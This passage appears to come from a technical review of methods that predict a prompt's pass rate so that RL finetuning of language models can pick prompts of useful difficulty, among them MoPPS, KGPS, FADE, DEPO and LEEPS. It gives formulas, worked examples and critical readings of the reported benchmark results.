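The hours include generation, parameter updates and other overhead, so they are a fair measure of total training time. The rollout counts are harder to interpret because each covers training only up to the checkpoint with the best benchmark average. On another training set, the 7B model used 3.4 million rollouts with GRESO and 11.4 million with dynamic sampling, but part of that gap could come from one run peaking earlier.

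Some of the saving also comes from generating smaller batches, rather than from prediction. After the first round of generation, GRESO estimates how many more prompts it needs and adds a margin of 25%. If 26 mixed groups are missing and 60% of groups so far were mixed, it tries about 54 more prompts, where the dynamic-sampling baseline would try another 384. Adding this change to dynamic sampling reduced its rollouts early in training, but the number rose again as mixed groups became rarer, while GRESO's stayed low.

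GRESO reduces the compute needed for training but doesn't improve the model's accuracy. Raising the target share of zero-variance groups from 25% to 100%, which in effect turns the skipping off, lowered average accuracy only from 48.5% to 48.4%. GRESO also treats all prompts without a streak alike, whether the model solves them half the time or one time in twenty. A later section covers how history filters perform when the number of generated tokens is held equal.

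### A running estimate of the pass rate

*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the pass rate p itself. Its method, model predictive prompt selection (MoPPS), gives every prompt a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of p that is set by two parameters, α and β. The curve normally starts flat, at α = β = 1. After a group of G rollouts with k correct, the trainer adds k to α and G − k to β. The estimate of p is α/(α + β).

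MoPPS also discounts old results. At each update, the new parameters are

α′ = λα + (1 − λ)α₀ + k  and  β′ = λβ + (1 − λ)β₀ + G − k

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and α₀ and β₀ are the starting values. The first two terms pull the old distribution back towards the starting one before the new results come in. The example below uses λ = 0.5 to make the effect easy to see.

| Stage | α, β | Estimate of p | Standard deviation |
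|---|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 correct out of 8 | 3, 7 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Discount before the next results | 2, 4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 5 correct out of the next 8 | 7, 7 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Without the discount, the final estimate would be 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The discounted estimate follows the improvement more quickly but is less certain. It also stays uncertain, because at λ = 0.5 and G = 8 the record can never carry more weight than 16 rollouts.

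MoPPS chooses a batch by Thompson sampling: it draws one random value from each candidate prompt's Beta distribution and selects the prompts whose draws are closest to a target, usually 0.5. Prompts with little history get tried more often this way. Suppose a prompt is selected only if its draw falls between 0.4 and 0.6. A prompt with 2 successes in 8 attempts has an estimated pass rate of 0.30 and a 21% chance of selection, about the same chance as a new prompt. With 29 successes in 98 attempts and no discounting, the estimate is the same, but the chance is only about 2%.

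However, MoPPS applies the discount only when it selects a prompt, so a skipped prompt's distribution never widens, however much the model changes. After eight failures in eight attempts, a prompt has α = 1 and β = 9, and its chance of a draw between 0.4 and 0.6 stays at 1% until it is selected again, even if that takes a thousand steps. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.25 fails all eight attempts one time in ten, so bad luck alone can keep good prompts from being selected for a long time.

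Qu and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.5 between predicted and observed pass rates across mathematics, number puzzles and geometry. The correlation rose during training and then levelled off. When they measured all prompts once before training and never updated the estimates, the correlation fell over time and accuracy was worse in the later stages of training.

They also prove a bound on the error of the estimate. If p changes by at most δ per step, then with a stated probability

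εₜ < λ(εₜ₋₁ + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η

where εₜ is the error at step t and η allows for sampling noise. This gives little reassurance. Repeating the inequality leads to a limit of ½ + (λδ + η)/(1 − λ), which is always above 0.5, and a trainer who guesses 0.5 for every prompt can never be wrong by more than 0.5.

The training results are better evidence. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the MATH problems, with the number of rollouts in brackets.

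| Model | Random prompts | MoPPS | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6% (737,000) | 51.8% (737,000) | 52.0% (2,933,000) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.3% (287,000) | 62.2% (287,000) | 62.4% (1,147,000) |

MoPPS came within 0.2 points of dynamic sampling with a quarter of the rollouts. Its lead over random selection comes partly from stability, since performance collapsed during the random runs on MATH. MoPPS also has benefits beyond avoiding zero-variance groups. With PPO and one rollout per prompt, where there are no groups to compare, it raised accuracy on the Countdown number puzzle from 62.3% to 69.1%.

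### Letting the uncertainty grow between visits

A skipped prompt's estimate should become less certain as training continues. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (DPS; Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by assigning each prompt one of three states, depending on whether its sampled answers are all wrong, mixed or all correct. DPS uses each prompt's results to estimate how likely it is to move from one state to another. At every step, it updates the forecast for all prompts, including those it did not select, and then picks the ones most likely to be mixed.

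With its default starting values, DPS gives an unseen prompt a one-in-three chance of a mixed group. One mixed result raises the forecast for the next step to 40%, and one all-wrong or all-correct result lowers it to 30%. The trainer therefore picks prompts with a mixed result first, then new prompts, then prompts with an all-wrong or all-correct result. If the trainer skips a prompt for long enough, the forecast drifts back to one in three.

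*Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) uses a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. Its method, KGPS, stores an estimate ψ of each prompt's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the variance P of that estimate. Each training step has two parts.

1. *Predict.* Add Q to the variance of every prompt. Q is proportional to how far the last update moved the model's parameters, so a large update makes all the estimates less certain.
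2. *Update.* For each prompt with new results, move the estimate towards the observed log-odds by a fraction K = P/(P + R), and reduce the variance to (1 − K)P. R is the noise in the measurement, 1/(G·p(1 − p)), with the current estimate in place of p.

Suppose a prompt starts at p = 0.5 with P = 1, and two of its eight rollouts are correct. The measurement noise R is 0.5, so K is 0.67. The log-odds estimate moves from 0 to −0.73, which corresponds to p = 0.32, and P falls to 0.33. One standard deviation either side of the estimate covers pass rates from 0.21 to 0.46.

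Now suppose the trainer skips the prompt for 100 steps, and each step adds 0.01 to the variance. The estimate is still 0.32, but the range has widened to 0.13–0.60. The next results get a weight of 0.70 instead of 0.37.

If all eight rollouts fail, the observed log-odds are minus infinity, so the code has to replace the zero pass rate with a small positive one. The published equations do this for the measurement noise R but not for the observation.

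KGPS then selects the prompts with the highest expected value of p(1 − p), given the uncertainty in each estimate. More uncertainty raises this score only for some prompts and only up to a point, so Zhu and colleagues are only partly right that growing variance keeps raising a skipped prompt's score until the trainer returns to it. When the estimate is near 0.5, more uncertainty lowers the score, because p(1 − p) is already at its peak there. When the estimate is about 0.05, more uncertainty raises the score from 0.045 to at most 0.08, then lowers it. A skipped prompt with that estimate can therefore go unselected indefinitely if enough others score above 0.08. A prompt known to have a pass rate of 0.1, for example, scores 0.09.

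### How much KGPS gains over MoPPS

On MATH with Qwen3-0.6B, the predicted pass rates were off by about 0.15 on average with KGPS and about 0.40 with MoPPS. The KGPS error is close to the lowest possible for prompts the model solves half the time. Even a perfect prediction for those prompts would appear to be off by 0.14 on average, because the pass rate it is compared with is measured from only eight rollouts.

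The 0.40 average probably overstates the error in MoPPS's estimates. MoPPS selects prompts whose random draws lie near 0.5. If the comparison scored those draws, nearly every prediction was about 0.5, and each zero-variance group counted as an error of about 0.5. Each method also chose its own prompts, so the two averages cover different sets. The version of MoPPS that Zhu and colleagues describe leaves out the term (1 − λ)α₀, which pulls α towards its starting value. Without that term, α shrinks towards zero for a prompt that keeps failing, which makes the prompt even less likely to be selected again.

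They trained four models on MATH. The table shows their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. All methods used 296,000 rollouts except dynamic sampling, whose rollout counts are in brackets.

| Model | Random | GRESO | MoPPS | KGPS | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.1% | 28.9% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 30.7% (1,024,000) |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.9% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 51.7% | 50.8% (2,310,000) |
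| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 62.2% | 61.3% (1,819,000) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.1% | 47.5% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 55.4% (1,744,000) |

KGPS did best with every model, and its predictions took almost no time. Its run with the 0.6B model took 10.7 hours, compared with 10.9 for random selection and 24.7 for dynamic sampling.

The size of the gain is less certain, because the baselines scored higher when Qu and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek model on MATH with a similar number of rollouts. On the five benchmarks that both papers used, their model averaged 55.0% before training, 59.3% after training on random prompts and 62.2% after training with MoPPS. The KGPS paper reports averages after training of 48.4% for random prompts, 52.5% for MoPPS and 59.5% for KGPS.

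The random baseline in the KGPS paper scored lower after training than the untrained model did in the other paper, and KGPS scored lower than MoPPS did in that other paper. Differences in set-up, such as the limit on answer length, may explain this. But KGPS's lead of 7.4 points over MoPPS on this model is probably due largely to an unusually weak baseline. The leads of about 1.6 points on the two smaller models are a more cautious estimate of its advantage.

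Ablations of KGPS on Qwen3-0.6B support using variable uncertainty. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.6% when Q was held constant, and to 72.7% when the score ignored the variance.

### One ability estimate for all prompts

KGPS increases the uncertainty of its pass-rate estimate for a skipped prompt but can't detect whether the prompt has become easier. Results on other prompts could help. If the model has just improved at algebra, its pass rate has probably also risen on algebra problems it hasn't tried for a while.

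Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, separate the model's ability from the difficulty of each prompt. FADE, the factored ability–difficulty filter, predicts the log-odds of success as

log( p/(1 − p) ) = z·θ − b

Here θ is a list of 32 numbers that describes the model's current ability, and all prompts share it. Each prompt has its own difficulty b and a list z of 32 numbers that measure how much the prompt depends on each part of θ. Before training starts, a text encoder produces z from the prompt's wording, so the method does not rely on past rewards alone.

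The trainer updates θ after every batch and discounts old evidence about it quickly. It updates b only when it uses the prompt, and discounts old evidence about b slowly. The rates differ because a prompt's pass rate became a poor predictor after about 100 steps, while the order of difficulty among similar prompts lasted for hundreds.

Suppose two prompts with b = 2 depend on a single skill, the first strongly (z = 1) and the second weakly (z = 0.2). At θ = 0, both have a predicted pass rate of 0.12. If results on other prompts raise θ to 1.5, the predictions rise to 0.38 and 0.15, although the trainer has tried neither prompt.

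However, FADE can't represent an equal improvement on all prompts by changing θ. The procedure for computing z centres the encoder's output, so each of the 32 numbers averages zero over the training set. Any change in θ therefore raises the predicted log-odds for some prompts and lowers them for others, leaving the average unchanged. FADE can capture a general improvement only through b, one visited prompt at a time.

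Duncun and colleagues compared predicted pass rates with the results of eight fresh rollouts for each of 2,048 prompts, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table shows rank correlations, with mean squared errors in brackets. CDAS is another tracker based on past results.

| Predictor | First epoch | Third epoch |
|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.38 (0.204) | 0.81 (0.132) |
| CDAS | 0.46 (0.179) | 0.83 (0.136) |
| FADE | 0.68 (0.134) | 0.91 (0.104) |

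The advantage is largest in the first epoch, when most prompts have no history. Much of it seems to come from the text. Replacing z with random numbers lowered the rank correlation over the whole run from 0.82 to 0.66, almost the same as without any shared ability term (0.65).

Putting FADE's estimates into GRESO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.1% to 41.2% for the Qwen model, and from 15.2% to 16.6% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The standard deviation over three runs was about 0.3 points. The rollout count included any rollouts a method used to measure prompts in advance. The predictor took 0.06 GPU-hours.

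The reported figures are inconsistent, though. Training for 450 steps with 256 prompts per step and an average of eight rollouts per prompt gives 0.92 million rollouts, not the stated 1.44 million. Those steps also cover at most 115,200 of the 150,000 training problems, so in ordinary shuffled training no prompt would have come up twice and GRESO would have had no streaks to act on. The error for predicting one set of rollouts from another also looks too high. It is reported as 0.073, but two independent sets of eight rollouts from the same model should differ by a mean square of at most 0.0625. A shared ability term is a sound idea, but these results are weak evidence for how much it helps.

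### New and neglected prompts

Methods that rely on a prompt's own results have no data on it until its first group of rollouts. Collecting a first group for every prompt takes little compute on a small training set. One pass over the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight rollouts each, takes 60,000 rollouts. When Qu and colleagues started MoPPS with such a pass, the 1.5B model learned faster early on but averaged 51.7% at the end, compared with 51.8% without it. KGPS starts with a full pass of random selection, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. But with 150,000 prompts, the first pass takes 586 steps at 256 prompts per step, which is more than many complete training runs take.

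Later passes add few observations. A budget of 296,000 rollouts allows about 37,000 groups, or an average of five per MATH problem. Selection distributes these groups unevenly, so a rarely selected prompt may have only one, sampled when the model was much weaker.

An estimate that is too low can also persist, because the trainer doesn't generate rollouts for the prompt and so never gets the results that would correct it. An estimate that is wrongly near 0.5 is corrected at once, because the trainer selects that prompt. The usual checks miss this problem because they measure the prediction errors of MoPPS and KGPS on the batches that the methods selected. A trainer could measure it by filling a small share of every batch at random and comparing predictions with results on only those prompts. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, but it would also refresh old estimates.

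Even with random checks, a prompt that the trainer has never used has no past results from which to predict its pass rate. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) criticises prompt-specific predictors for this limitation and proposes a small model that learns from the results on all prompts. This is one of several ways to predict a pass rate without past results on the prompt itself.

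## Predicting a prompt's pass rate without past results on it

A trainer can estimate an untried prompt's pass rate by running a second network on the question or by using results from similar questions. Some training methods already compute a usable estimate as part of their normal operation, and the trainer can also use other models' results on the prompt, which may exist before training starts.

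### Networks that read the question

Reading a question takes far less computation than answering it. A network processes a 200-token question in one forward pass, while the model must generate 8,000 tokens to produce eight 1,000-token answers, one token at a time within each answer.

*Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCL, which trains a value model to estimate the current model's chance of success on a prompt. The trainer then picks prompts with estimates near 50%. The paper reports that this finds prompts of intermediate difficulty 12.1 times faster than generating rollouts does on MATH, and 16.9 times faster on DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems. These speedups are for the search for prompts, not for training as a whole.

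Other groups have used PCL as a baseline, with mixed results. *HeaPA* (2026) reports that PCL did substantially better than GRPO on one set of mathematics problems, but its version of PCL used the model being trained as the estimator instead of a separate network. In *Actor-Curator* (2026), PCL did worse than the paper's own selector in 100-step runs with a 3B model.

DEPO, introduced by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, reads the question with BERT, a small language model that encodes text but doesn't generate it. Training runs as follows:

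1. For the first 100 steps, train with ordinary GRPO and let the estimator learn from the results of every group.
2. After that, give the estimator the text of each candidate question and get a predicted pass rate p̂.
3. Generate rollouts only for questions with p̂ between 0.2 and 0.8.
4. Score the rollouts, then update the model with GRPO and the estimator with the new pass rates.

The estimator's loss has three terms:

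L = L_pass + 0.5 · L_wording + 3 · L_rank

With a for the share of correct rollouts in the group, the main term is

L_pass = −[ a log p̂ + (1 − a) log(1 − p̂) ]

On average, L_pass is lowest when p̂ equals the true pass rate. Squared error is lowest at the same point but corrects confident mistakes more slowly. If the estimator predicts 0.95 and all eight rollouts fail, the gradient at its output is 0.95 with L_pass and 0.045 with squared error.

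L_wording trains a second output to predict the model's perplexity on the question, which is higher when the model assigns the wording a lower probability. L_rank compares pairs of questions and penalises the estimator unless the easier one's p̂ is higher by at least a margin m. This stops the predictions from bunching around the average. But it also pushes apart the predictions for questions whose true pass rates differ by less than m, so p̂ probably exaggerates differences, and its limits of 0.2 and 0.8 may not correspond to true pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Zhao and colleagues found that a larger weight on L_rank made the filter discard more questions. Accuracy peaked when it discarded about 41% of them.

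The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 steps.

| Model | Training data | GRPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DAPO-Math-17K | 37.9% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DAPO-Math-17K | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Open-R1 | 51.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Nemotron-Math | 50.1% | 51.6% |

Training the 1.5B model with the filter took 530 GPU-hours, compared with 528 for GRPO. The full DAPO method reached 39.8% in 905 GPU-hours. When Zhao and colleagues replaced its dynamic sampling with the DEPO filter, it reached 40.3% in 530. The gain over GRPO was smallest where most questions already suited the model's ability, as one would expect from a filter that removes unsuitable questions.

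The paper doesn't report the prediction error for individual questions or the share of mixed groups. It shows that the average predicted reward follows the average actual reward, but an estimator that gave every question the same average value would show the same match. Training reward also rose sharply once the filter was turned on, but some of that rise must come from the selection itself, since the filter removes questions the model would fail.

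A side experiment gives a better idea of how well the estimator predicts. Zhao and colleagues used it to divide test questions between the two trained models, sending a question to the 1.5B model if p̂ was at least 0.75 and to the 7B model otherwise. On MATH, the 1.5B model received 26% of the questions, and the combined score was 62.4%. Sending it a random 26% would have given about 60.0%, and the 7B model alone scored 63.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the combined score was 87.1%, against about 85.8% for a random division. The estimator therefore does slightly better than chance on new questions.

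After the warm-up, DEPO has the same feedback problem as the history-based methods, except that an estimate that is too low can persist for a whole type of problem instead of a single prompt. DARE also trains its estimator alongside the model, but its sampling rule never fully excludes a prompt, so such errors can be detected.

### Reusing a critic

PPO and similar methods already train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, use the critic to select prompts as well. Their verifier gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a prompt with pass rate p has an average reward of 2p − 1. If the critic predicts a reward of V after reading only the prompt, its estimate of the pass rate is p_c = (V + 1)/2. The trainer combines this with the prompt's own record of S successes in N attempts:

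p̂ = (S + 3p_c)/(N + 3)

The critic's prediction therefore has the same weight as three rollouts. For a new prompt with p_c = 0.2, the estimate starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.51 if five of the first eight rollouts succeed.

Both S and N shrink by 1% with every batch of rollouts, so the estimate gradually depends less on old results and more on the critic. Suppose a prompt has failed eight times and the critic now predicts a pass rate of 0.5. The estimate starts at 0.14 and rises to 0.25 after 100 more batches, even though the prompt hasn't been tried again. MoPPS would leave its estimate for a skipped prompt unchanged.

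The trainer accepts a candidate with probability

0.3 + 0.7 · 4p̂(1 − p̂)

which is 1 at p̂ = 0.5, 0.55 at p̂ = 0.1 and 0.3 at the extremes. This is a mild preference compared with DEPO's cut-off.

The table compares it with uniform sampling. Both runs in each pair use the same critic and training recipe. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks for the 35B model and over three sets of competition problems for the 1.5B model.

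| Model | Rollouts per prompt | Uniform | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 8 | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 1 | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 30.2% | 30.4% |

The gains on the larger model are among the few results for prompt selection at this size. That model was trained on physics, chemistry and instruction following as well as mathematics. The gains on the smaller model are too small to be strong evidence that selection helps. Each score is the highest from its run, and Shen and colleagues didn't test how much results vary between runs. Selection also reduced the number of rollouts that dynamic sampling discarded.

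The prediction takes little extra computation only if training would use a critic anyway. Training and running the critic made each update 27% to 40% slower than in the paper's version of GRPO. A preregistered study, covered in the comparison at equal compute, also tests a filter based on a critic.

### Similar prompts with known results

LEEPS, the method by Liang and colleagues, takes its estimates from prompts that the model handles in a similar way internally. Before training, it runs every prompt through the model once and records the hidden state at the last token, a long list of numbers that the model computes on the way to its next word. It then finds each prompt's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity c, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. A training step with a batch of 256 prompts runs as follows:

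1. Draw 4,096 candidates at random.
2. Put the prompts whose latest group was mixed in an "exploit" pool. Put the rest, including prompts never tried, in an "explore" pool.
3. Estimate the pass rate of each prompt in the explore pool from the latest pass rates pⱼ of up to 64 neighbours that have results: p̂ = Σ cⱼpⱼ / Σ cⱼ.
4. Rank the explore pool by (1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|)/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the trainer has already used the prompt.
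5. Fill a share ρ of the batch from the top of this ranking. Fill the rest by random draws from the exploit pool, weighted by p(1 − p) from each prompt's latest group.
6. Generate the rollouts, update the model and record the results.

Suppose an untried prompt has three neighbours with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and pass rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Its estimated pass rate is the similarity-weighted average, 0.53, which is close to 0.5, so the prompt ranks near the top. If it had already been used three times without producing a group that contained both passes and failures, its score would be half as high for the same estimate.

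LEEPS chooses ρ so that about 90% of the batch should give mixed groups, based on each pool's recent results. If 95% of the exploit prompts and 60% of the explore prompts have lately given mixed groups, ρ is 0.14, which means about 37 of the 256 prompts are explore prompts. Raising the target to 95% hardly increased the actual share of mixed groups and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Averaging the neighbours' pass rates can give a prompt the highest possible score even when none of its neighbours would give a mixed group. This happens when the model always solves half of the neighbours and never solves the other half, which makes p̂ 0.5. Averaging the neighbours' values of p(1 − p) would give zero instead.

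Liang and colleagues trained three models on DAPO-Math-17K. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the number of rollouts in brackets. The history-based column gives the better of MoPPS and DPS.

| Model | Random prompts | History-based | LEEPS | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.0% (573,000) | 38.2% (573,000) | 39.2% (573,000) | 38.0% (1,260,000) |
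| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2% (369,000) | 45.8% (369,000) | 47.5% (369,000) | 45.6% (768,000) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% (328,000) | 23.1% (328,000) | 24.3% (328,000) | 24.2% (1,231,000) |

The neighbours account for much of the gain. When the trainer chose at random from the explore pool instead, the scores of the two Qwen models fell to 37.5% and 45.9%, removing about three quarters of their lead over random prompts. Selection took about two seconds per step.

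For the 1.5B model, the benefit was speed, since ordinary GRPO reached the same 39.2% but took 520 steps instead of 270. The 7B model's best score with GRPO was 46.5%, even in a run of 500 steps.

The Llama result is useful because *Prompt replay* (2026) warns against relying on Qwen2.5-Math alone. That model family can respond to spurious rewards, which can invalidate comparisons between training methods.

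DOTS, introduced by Sun and colleagues in 2025, takes new measurements of the pass rates on a reference set of prompts during training. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, a predictor trained on separately collected difficulty data then uses those results to estimate the pass rates of the other prompts. This keeps the measurements current but requires extra rollouts, unless the trainer also learns from them. Measuring 256 reference prompts takes as many rollouts as a training batch of 256 prompts.

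*Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) pools results over clusters of prompts. The method uses a text-embedding model to place each prompt in a network of similar ones, and sorts the prompts into 320 clusters, each with a single pass rate. New results update these pass rates and can move a prompt, or its neighbours, to another cluster. Once a prompt has results of its own, the method predicts its pass rate by averaging the cluster-based estimate and the prompt's own past pass rate.

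### How large the errors are

Liu and colleagues also compared predictors directly. They followed ordinary GRPO runs on about 150,000 mathematics problems and checked each prediction against the share of correct answers in eight fresh rollouts. The table shows the average error early and late in training, with the extra computing time in the last column. VIP fits a small statistical model to recent results.

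| Predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, early → late | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, early → late | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts before every step | 0.063 → 0.049 | 0.044 → 0.046 | 45–48 |
| Rollouts once, before training | 0.116 → 0.151 | 0.116 → 0.154 | 30–33 |
| PCL | 0.404 → 0.328 | 0.204 → 0.187 | 4–7 |
| MoPPS | 0.373 → 0.118 | 0.413 → 0.109 | not given |
| VIP | 0.373 → 0.084 | 0.413 → 0.084 | 0.05 |
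| Clusters of similar prompts | 0.290 → 0.123 | 0.197 → 0.075 | 0.12 |

MoPPS and VIP have identical errors early on, which suggests that both predicted 0.5 for every untried prompt. If so, 0.373 and 0.413 are the errors from guessing without any information about the prompt. PCL did slightly worse than that on the Qwen model, although Gao and colleagues report that their value model predicts difficulty accurately. Liu and colleagues ran PCL on different models and data, so the difference may come from the set-up. Still, the result shows that a network that reads prompts can predict badly in a new setting.

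Results from similar prompts helped most at the start of training. Late in training, VIP had a smaller error than the clusters on the Qwen model, because by then most prompts had results of their own.

The clusters also depend heavily on what the embedding model treats as similar. Two geometry questions can look alike but differ greatly in difficulty, so the default set-up gives the model a one-sentence instruction to capture a question's difficulty as well as its meaning. Without that sentence, the average error over the whole run rose from 0.183 to 0.309 for Qwen and from 0.131 to 0.302 for Llama.

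A predictor that pools old and new results also underestimates pass rates when the model improves. If a cluster has 2,000 old rollouts with a pass rate of 0.3 and 500 new ones with a pass rate of 0.6, the pooled estimate is only 0.36. When Liu and colleagues estimated the clusters' pass rates from recent results alone, the average error fell to 0.127 for Qwen and 0.119 for Llama.

They still kept the full history as the default because its predictions correlated better with actual pass rates (0.84 instead of 0.71 for Qwen), which they take to mean that it ranks prompts better. But the correlation probably compares batch averages. PCL's correlation on Llama was between 0.40 and 0.53 in each of three stages of training but −0.23 over the whole run, which can easily happen if its average prediction drifted the wrong way as the model improved. A correlation of batch averages wouldn't show whether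 the predictor can pick the right prompts within a batch.

The training results are encouraging but lack a uniform baseline. When the cluster estimates replaced PCL's value model, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.6% to 26.7% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 8.4% for Llama. With GRESO, it rose from 28.7% to 30.0% for Qwen and from 10.0% to 12.0% for Llama. Liu and colleagues count 21 improvements in 22 comparisons and calculate that this would happen by luck about one time in 90,000. Their calculation treats several benchmark scores from the same trained model as independent, but there were only six pairs of training runs. The average improved in all six, which would happen by luck one time in 64.

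In a test on code with a 7B model and 511 programming problems, the average prediction error was 0.176 for the clusters, 0.224 for MoPPS and 0.402 for PCL. With so few problems, each one soon has results of its own, and the predictors learned from code results throughout. Prediction is harder when a new subject arrives partway through training, because all earlier results come from other subjects and a method based on similarity has only distant neighbours to use. LEEPS detects when prompts have no neighbours and puts them in random order.

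### An estimate from the partition function

Some training methods produce an estimate of the pass rate as a by-product. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use a loss that moves the model towards a target distribution instead of simply raising the reward. In the target, each answer's probability is its probability under the previous version of the model, π_old, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). The partition function Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a small network learns to estimate it. For one answer with reward r, the loss is

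L = [ log Z(x) + log π(y | x) − log π_old(y | x) − r/β ]²

For a fixed model π, the best value of log Z(x) is the average of the other terms, with the sign reversed, over answers sampled from π_old:

log Z(x) = p/β + KL(π_old ‖ π)

The last term measures how far the update has moved the model. Multiplied by β, it stayed below 0.004 in their measurements, so they drop it:

p ≈ β log Z(x)

They set β to 0.05, so a value of 10 for log Z(x) means a pass rate of 0.5. Each training step runs as follows:

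1. Compute β log Z(x) for every prompt in the training set.
2. Select the 128 prompts with values closest to 0.5.
3. Generate eight rollouts for each and score them.
4. Add correct answers stored from recent steps, favouring prompts with large prediction errors.
5. Update the model and the small network with the loss above.

The name "partition function" is misleading here. The partition function that normalises the target is 1 − p + p·exp(1/β). With β = 0.05, multiplying its logarithm by β would give an estimated pass rate of 0.97 for a prompt with p = 0.5 and 0.85 for one with p = 0.05. The method works because each update moves the model only a short way towards the target, so the small network in effect learns the average reward. This makes the network a value model, much like PCL's, trained with squared error.

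The predictor is fast because it has only three layers and works from prompt embeddings that the trainer computes once. For the 1.5B model, scoring about 40,000 prompts took 0.035 seconds in a 308-second step.

Kim and colleagues don't report the error in their predicted pass rates. But when they changed the target pass rate from 0.5 to other values between 0.1 and 0.9, the model's accuracy on the selected prompts changed accordingly, so the predictions must be roughly right on average.

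The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on DeepScaleR. FlowRL, an earlier method of the same family, samples prompts uniformly.

| Model | GRPO | FlowRL | MoPPS | Partition function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.1% | 27.1% | 30.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 36.5% | 38.6% | 40.1% |

Without the stored answers in step 4, the 1.5B model scored 30.2%. Prompt selection alone therefore did about as well as MoPPS, and the full method's lead over MoPPS came from replaying stored answers. The 3.1-point gain over FlowRL may not come entirely from selection, since FlowRL anchors its target to the original model instead of the previous version.

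### The first tokens of an answer

A trainer could also generate only the beginning of an answer. One candidate signal is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the first T tokens:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where v runs over all possible tokens. There is little direct evidence that this predicts the pass rate, and good reason for doubt. Like answer disagreement, entropy can be low for a confident mistake as well as for a problem the model has mastered. It can also be high simply because there are many ways to begin a sentence. In the Sokoban experiments of Wang and colleagues, selection by entropy led to much lower success than selection by reward variance, although those rollouts were complete.

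*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) offers a different signal. Its method, LIFT, generates the opening of one answer, always taking the most probable token, and measures how much the question contributed to it:

Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The second term is the log-probability of the same token with the question removed. The score is near zero if the model would have written much the same opening without seeing the question. One generated opening also gives the score for every shorter length, and the trainer chooses the length using a random 10% of the prompts.

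Scoring prompts with LIFT took 3.7 to 9.1 times less computation than with SHIFT, which uses whole answers. LIFT had the highest average accuracy in three of six settings. But it ranks prompts by their estimated value for training and doesn't produce a pass rate, so a trainer can't use the score directly to find prompts near p = 0.5.

### Evidence from before training

The most reliable way to get initial pass-rate estimates is to measure every prompt with the model itself. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, this gave by far the smallest early errors apart from fresh rollouts at every step. Although the estimates were never updated, their average error over the whole Qwen run was 0.135, smaller than that of PCL, MoPPS, VIP or the default clusters. But the measurement took about 30 GPU-hours, and by the end of training most of the other methods had smaller errors.

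Outside evidence can replace some of that measurement. ThinkPrior, the method by Sha, Zhai and Zhao mentioned earlier, has such evidence ready before the first update. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), TrajVal does one trial run of reinforcement learning on about 3% of the prompts, then uses two inference passes to give every prompt a value that stays fixed. *HeaPA* has a teacher model check the difficulty of its prompts throughout training, and these checks take about 13% of the training time.

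The trainer must also decide how much weight to give such evidence. One way is to use the evidence to set the starting values of a Beta distribution like the one in MoPPS. If an outside pass rate q counts as w rollouts, the starting values are α = wq and β = w(1 − q).

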